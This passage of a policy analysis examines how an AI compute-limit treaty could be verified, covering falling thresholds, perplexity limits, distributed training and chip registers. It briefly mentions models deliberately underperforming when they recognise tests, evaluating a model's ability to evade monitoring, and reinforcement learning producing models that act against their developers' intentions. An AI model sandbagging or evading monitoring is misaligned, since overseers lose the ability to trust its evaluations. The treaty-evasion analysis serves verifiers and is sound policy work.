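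Long reasoning also takes chips, which inspectors can count, so it doesn't entirely avoid compute controls. But to limit it, a treaty would have to cap the total number of chips or restrict how they are used. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged in 2024 that rules might eventually have to cover inference, which they considered difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They suggested using strong security to keep the model's parameters inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely.

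Extra reasoning also has diminishing returns. A weak model that searches for longer eventually stops finding better answers, and its owner then needs a better model. But long reasoning can help produce that better model, which makes a verifier's job harder. A state could have a permitted model spend a week on hard problems, keep the correct answers, and train a new model to reach them quickly. Most of the compute would go into inference, and only the last step would look like training.

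### Lowering the threshold over time

Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit every year. The draft treaty lets its technical body propose this, and a formula could make the reductions automatic. A limit that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and halved every eight months would reach 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years, matching the example above.

The formula would need the right rate of efficiency improvement. If efficiency improved fivefold a year, the limit after four years would be about ten times too high. If it improved only 2.1-fold, the limit would be a third of what was necessary and would prohibit a lot of harmless work. Gundlach and colleagues show that even a precise measurement can mislead. In their comparisons, a series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency over an LSTM, but nothing over an ordinary Transformer. This is because the LSTM becomes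 less efficient relative to modern models as the models grow, even if nobody invents anything. Treaty bodies would do better to compare new methods with those of the previous year than with those of 2012.

A lower limit is also harder to enforce. By Shavit's method, inspectors would need to examine fewer than 80 out of 100,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but almost 5,000 to have the same chance of catching one of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more people become able to break the agreement as the threshold falls. Each reduction would put some ordinary businesses under inspection for the first time, and they would presumably lobby against it.

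For these reasons a falling threshold could delay a capability but probably can't keep it out of reach permanently. If a capability needs a hundred times more compute than the limit allows, a developer who obeys the limit will reach it after about four and a half years at the rate Ho and colleagues found, or three years at the newer rate. That delay might be worthwhile to a government that wanted a few years to prepare its defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it is much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last.

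The limit might also slow algorithmic progress itself. Some methods show their value only in large runs, so a ban on large runs makes them harder to discover as well as to use. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from regulation or an energy shortage, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If they are right, the table above is too pessimistic about a strict treaty, because its rates come from a period when training budgets grew several-fold every year. But their evidence comes mainly from two past changes, and they did not study distillation or reasoning.

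### Whether states could restrict the research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes frontier training more efficient or that could defeat the treaty's verification methods. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

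Research on algorithms leaves little for an inspector to see. Training the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested takes a few minutes on one H100 at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The draft treaty therefore relies on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services to notice if a group of well-known researchers stopped publishing or moved to a secret institute.

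Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for methods that came from restricted research. Because medium-sized runs may use only methods from an approved list, an unfamiliar method in the submitted code would be evidence that somebody had done such research. This should work well against a company that wants to use a discovery commercially, but less well against a government, which could keep its discovery out of the declared runs.

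The approach was more likely to work when only people could do the research. A state can now have AI agents search for better training methods, and agents don't give interviews or become whistleblowers. If an inspector saw only chip activity, most of this work would look like ordinary inference, with an occasional small experiment. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI would make their proposal less effective. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as one remedy, designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024 models, but that it might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. A state would also have to show that it had kept no copy without the restriction.

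Limits on research are therefore most likely to slow work that needs many people or large experiments. A small government team looking for modest improvements would be very hard to catch, but the limits could still matter a great deal if the biggest gains appear only at scale.

### Why the frontier may still need a lot of compute

Better algorithms also help the developers who already have the most chips. If a new method cuts the compute needed to train every model to a fifth, a company with a hundred times as much compute as its rivals keeps that advantage and can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore argue that the frontier may continue to require very large amounts of compute even as older capabilities come to require much less. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues would strengthen this argument, because the largest developers would gain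 more than everyone else.

This is a good defence of laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which aim to identify the most advanced models and impose duties on the companies that make them. New risks would tend to appear first in very large training runs, which regulators would already be monitoring. By the time a small group could afford the same capability, governments and companies might have had a few years to prepare.

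This argument is a weaker defence of a treaty that prohibits frontier training, because the largest developers have stopped such training and no longer stay ahead of anybody. A state training in secret gets closer to the frontier every year as its methods improve. The treaty has to keep everyone below a particular capability, and the smallest amount of compute that can produce that capability is therefore what matters.

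### Limiting perplexity instead

If the trouble is that compute predicts capability less and less well, developers could limit something closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in the text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

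log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better. Researchers also call the logarithmic version pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to emerge at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which supported limits on how capable superintelligence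 becomes relative to people.

Perplexity has an important advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because it reflects algorithmic improvements that a FLOP count does not. When a better pretraining method gets more out of the same chips, perplexity falls, so the developer reaches the limit sooner.

But perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the figures are right, a perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The figures may not be entirely comparable, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that time and tested the models on a small amount of text. Pretraining began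 to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but named three drawbacks. Ifeng's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. First, a perplexity limit can stop the wrong model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 earlier, although it scored 137 for capability and o3 scored 149. Second, developers could make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. Third, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed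 to recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models, regardless of perplexity, improved about twice as fast, by 13.3 points a year. A perplexity limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, or to a world with a limit, where developers would concentrate on whatever it didn't restrict. Progress could well be faster than half the current rate if they did.

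Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that a limit would be good but prefer other ways of slowing development. They would use it as one part of a larger set of rules. That seems about right for companies that want to slow down together. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

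### Whether an outsider could check these measures

Someone who has the model can easily measure its perplexity with very little compute. An inspector could bring text that people wrote after the model finished training, run the test in a data center that both sides trust, and keep a hash of the model to compare with later copies.

Comparing companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a page, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 150. If one developer splits the page into 200 tokens and the other into 260, their log-perplexities are 0.75 and 0.58, and only the second has fallen below a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters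 instead of tokens would solve this, and Ivanov made a similar correction.

Deliberate cheating is a more serious problem. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z can be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. An inspector would notice that trick immediately, but a developer might find subtler ones, such as making the model slightly overconfident and then correcting this in a later stage of training. To rule this out, the inspector would have to check the training itself, which brings back all the difficulties of re-running it.

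A rival government would find Kaplan's additional measures even harder to trust. A model may perform worse on purpose when it recognises a test, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that model evaluation was too immature to verify many important properties. To learn how much AI speeds up a company's research, a rival government would have to rely mostly on the company's own staff and records.

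None of these measures can be observed from outside the building. A data center that trains a model to a perplexity of 1.9 draws no more power than one that runs the same chips for the same time and reaches only 2.1. A test covers only the model that the developer hands over, so a verifier would still have to account for the chips to confirm that there was no better one.

Perplexity could help with that older task. If inspectors measured it at declared sites, where they already knew how much compute each run had used, they could see how quickly methods were improving and lower the compute threshold to match. These measurements would not reveal a method that a state had discovered and was using only in secret.

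## Whether training across many sites escapes a compute limit

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, but the chips do not all have to be in one building. In distributed training, a developer trains one model on chips at several sites. If this works well over ordinary connections, a verifier who searches for large data centers could miss a forbidden run, even though the run uses at least as much compute as it would at a single site.

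### Why developers have kept chips together

When several groups of chips share a training step, each group usually holds a copy of the model and calculates adjustments from its own share of the data. The groups then average their adjustments before any of them starts the next step, to keep the copies the same. Chips may exchange updates several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

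Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes. A full set of adjustments is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. A site that sent a full set after every ten-second step would need a connection of

1,600 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds = 160 gigabits a second.

Connections inside a data center are fast enough to share every training update, but ordinary internet connections aren't. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years if every update were shared at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed.

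### Training alone for many steps

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a way for sites to communicate much less often during training. The name stands for distributed low-communication training.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site compares its new parameters with the ones it started from, which gives the total change it has made.
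4. The sites average their changes and use the average to update the shared model. The update also carries over some of the direction of earlier ones.
5. Every site takes the new shared model and begins again.

With M sites, the average in step 4 is

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ_start − θ_site),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. If H is 500, the site in the example sends its 200 gigabytes once every 5,000 seconds instead of every ten. That takes 0.32 gigabits a second, which many office buildings have.

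Each site also has to receive the combined update, so it needs about the same capacity in the other direction. The figure of 0.32 assumes that data flows steadily while the chips keep training. If the chips had to stop while the data moved over a connection of one gigabit a second, they would be idle about a quarter of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduces the waiting by sending the model in pieces during training.

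Memory also limits training across many sites, because each site normally holds the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the example model, with 100 billion parameters, needs 1.6 terabytes at each site, the memory of 20 H100s. A model ten times larger needs 200 H100s at each site. Some methods divide the model itself among sites, but the largest example Epoch AI gives has only 8 billion parameters.

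The arithmetic also doesn't measure how much the model learns. When sites train separately for hundreds of steps, their copies of the model diverge slightly, so the same compute may produce a weaker model.

### How much efficiency is lost

In the original experiments, on models of at most 400 million parameters, DiLoCo with eight groups of chips did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But Epoch AI calculates from later results, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025), that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the loss keeps growing at the same rate, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

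Google's newest version seems to lose less performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each group of chips work at its own speed, so one slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others. The researchers found that models of up to 9 billion parameters performed equally well whether trained across eight groups or in the ordinary way. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, against 70.1 percent with ordinary training. But the average for ordinary training varied by 0.4 points across simulated rates of hardware failure, so a modest loss might not show up in these tests.

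*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This was more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronised training would have been over similar connections. The method can also combine chips of different generations in one run, which is useful to Google and would also suit a state that had collected whatever chips it could get.

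### Training over the internet

The 2025 policy paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes training by large companies across their own data centers from training by communities over the internet. The community projects are much smaller, but they are the hardest test of training across many sites because they use the slowest connections.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. In 2025 Nous Research trained Consilience, which has four times as many parameters. Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when it was announced in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with no more than 20 at a time.

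The table compares the three with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. The FLOP figures use the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
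| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In a central cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were training 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1's chips were training about 82 percent of the time, with a model a seventh of the size. Much of the improvement came from compressing the updates by a factor of more than 146. Each Covenant participant sent only the largest changes, in approximate form, and saved the rest for later rounds.

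The 94.5 percent figure measures how busy the chips were, not how much the model learned per FLOP. Covenant did slightly better than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with less compute, but worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in their data and training methods. The results show that a run over the internet can produce a model comparable to a good one from 2023, but not what the same compute would have achieved at a single site.

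Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Colossus 2 could do all of Covenant-72B's training computation in roughly a quarter of an hour.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites. The model's attempts at a task are text, which takes little bandwidth to send, and a site can keep generating attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model. But for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a central cluster.

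### Companies that train across their own data centers

Frontier companies already train across more than one data center, but they use fast private connections and share updates after every step. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, this way, according to a passage from its technical report quoted in *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*. Each large group of chips held one copy of the model, according to *multicluster training*, which also quotes Mark Russinovich of Microsoft as calling training across data centers "inevitable" at the scale companies are reaching.

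The distances between sites have since grown. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. A smaller company can now rent a similar setup. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service, launched in October, that combines two data centers 83 kilometres apart into a single cluster.

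Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger training run, one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that needs 10 gigawatts. The run would use 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. A signal would get round the network in about 24 milliseconds. Sharing updates after every step would require 6 million gigabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to a run of 100 days.

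Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power, because using several sites requires more permits and engineering and adds more things that can fail. Every site in its example would draw at least 300 megawatts, and satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10. So distributed training at frontier scale is already practical for companies that have no reason to hide.

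### How far internet training could grow

Compute for the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier runs has grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks internet connections won't be the main obstacle, because developers can combine several ways of saving bandwidth. It doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips, and doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

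One estimate of how large AI training over the internet could become draws on two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By these comparisons, today's internet training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

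This is reassuring about volunteer projects but much less so about governments. A state that wanted to train in secret wouldn't have to recruit volunteers. It could buy or commandeer the chips and lay private fibre between its sites. A lack of chips holds back internet projects, but it would hold back a state only if other countries kept track of who had chips.

### Adding up a run across declared sites

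If a developer splits a run among declared sites, inspectors can find all the chips but may not realise that they are working on the same model. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer rents chips from five cloud companies in three countries, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. The run would use twice the limit even though no single site exceeded it. One of the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order had this gap because it covered only clusters in a single data center.

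The remedy is to count compute by model rather than by building. Each owner would report what its chips had worked on, and someone would have to combine the reports across companies and borders. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include reporting of compute use, but only two require companies that rent out chips to check their customers' identities.

Shavit's training records could help catch a developer who left a site out of the reports. A site in a distributed run regularly receives changes to the model that its own training did not produce. Inspectors who re-ran part of the record would find a point where the parameters jumped for no visible reason, and the developer would have to show where the change came from. Inspectors could then follow the run to the next site if they had the right to enter it. If that site was in a country outside the agreement,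 they might get no further.

Re-running a training run is also harder when sites work at their own speed, because the result depends on when each update arrived. Google's system keeps a log that lets engineers replay a run exactly. A verifier could ask for a similar log, but would need assurance that the developer hadn't altered it.

### Hidden sites that work together

Inspectors could not add up the compute used in a run split among small undeclared sites until they had found the sites. The table shows roughly how many sites a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need to finish in 100 days. The last two columns assume that Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss holds for any number of sites.

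| H100s at each site | Sites, with no efficiency loss | Sites, with the estimated loss | Total H100s, with the estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 37,000 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 65 | 65,000 |
| 100 | 290 | 1,140 | 114,000 |

The bottom row may be unrealistic, because a site with 100 H100s could not hold a model of the size usual for such a run. A site with 1,000 chips could, and its cooling and power use would not distinguish it from many ordinary commercial buildings.

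But using many small sites also gives a verifier more chances to find one. If each of 65 sites had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, the verifier would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If each had a 1 percent chance, that would fall to 48 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a disguise that worked at one site would probably work at the others. But one discovery could also lead to the rest through suppliers, staff or network connections. A state would also need many more people to build and run 65 sites than one, so there would be more potential whistleblowers.

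Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worry about exempting small clusters, mainly because several could be combined. Ignoring data centers with too few chips for a large run would save a verifier a lot of work. But distributed training could let several exempt sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, do together what none could do alone. They point out that developers use a few large data centers when nobody restricts them, but someone breaking a treaty would accept a less efficient method to stay hidden. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

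INTELLECT-1 shows how low an exemption might have to be. Each machine had eight H100s, half the number an owner could keep unregistered under the institute's later draft treaty. The run used 6 × 10²² FLOP, so it would have needed permission, but inspectors would have had no reason to visit any of the participants.

### Registering chips instead of buildings

Splitting a training run across many sites takes at least as many chips as running it at one site, and probably more, which is another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a register of where chips are. If the register were complete, a state that wanted 65,000 chips for a secret run would have to take them from registered sites. Inspectors would notice they were missing whether the state moved them to one building or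 65.

A register misses any chips hidden before it began, such as some of the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. Distributed training makes hidden chips more dangerous, because their owner wouldn't have to gather them in one building that a satellite could find.

It also matters which chips the register covers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave home-computer graphics cards to later research. These cards have too little memory to hold a large model, but methods that split a model across many machines are designed to get round that. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a volunteer network. That is tiny compared with a frontier model, but registering every gaming computer would hardly be practical.

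### Limiting the connections between chips

The draft treaty includes an option to restrict the connections between chips, which would also make it hard for registered chips to take part in a distributed run. Scher and Thiergart consider these bandwidth limits especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow one to anything else. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. Five of the eight proposals include such a limit.

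Inference needs far less bandwidth than ordinary training. If each of the 128 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, at two bytes each, the group would send out about 4 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would be enough. Under that limit, the 200-gigabyte update in the earlier example would take 44 hours to send. Compressing it with Covenant's method would shrink it to about 22 gigabits and cut the time to less than 40 minutes.

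A bandwidth limit could therefore still allow a slow distributed run of a model that size. The limit would work better against larger models. Each compressed update for a trillion-parameter model would take about six hours, and nobody has shown that such heavy compression works well at that scale. Negotiators would have to set the limit close to what inference needs and review it as compression improved.

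Reinforcement learning complicates matters further because a site that generates attempts sends out only text, like a site that serves customers. But the site generating attempts also has to receive new copies of the model regularly, so the bandwidth limit has to apply to incoming data as well. At 10 megabits a second, a copy with 32 billion parameters takes 14 hours to arrive.

### Watching network traffic

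At a declared site, a network tap could record every update that leaves or arrives. An inference site that regularly exchanged many gigabytes with another data center would be suspicious even if nobody could read the contents.

Traffic between hidden sites is harder to use for detection. Unlike a single secret data center, several sites training together must exchange data over outside connections, which an intelligence agency might intercept. But a site that needs a third of a gigabit per second, or much less with compression, has traffic like that of many other businesses, and its owner would presumably encrypt the data. Only two of the eight proposals include intercepting communications or breaking into networks to find hidden chips.

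### Why the Oxford report still finds verification possible

Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training loses little efficiency, so that their conclusions will still hold if the technology develops in ways that make verification harder. This assumption goes beyond the evidence so far, which comes from models much smaller than frontier models and includes some loss of efficiency. The main consequence of the assumption is that rules have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

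They still expect verification to be possible because their scheme, which uses monitoring hardware in every data center and a jointly verified facility, doesn't depend on the size of a building. A run split among 50 declared sites would need more equipment and inspectors than one at a single site, but the checks would be much the same.

The scheme needs the cooperation of whoever owns the chips. Harack and colleagues say that satellites and intelligence can reveal a country's broad activities, such as its investment in computing and power, but are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing. Their optimism therefore applies only to chips that the verifier knows about. If a state has hidden enough chips for a forbidden run, distributed training lets it spread them among buildings that nobody has a reason to inspect.
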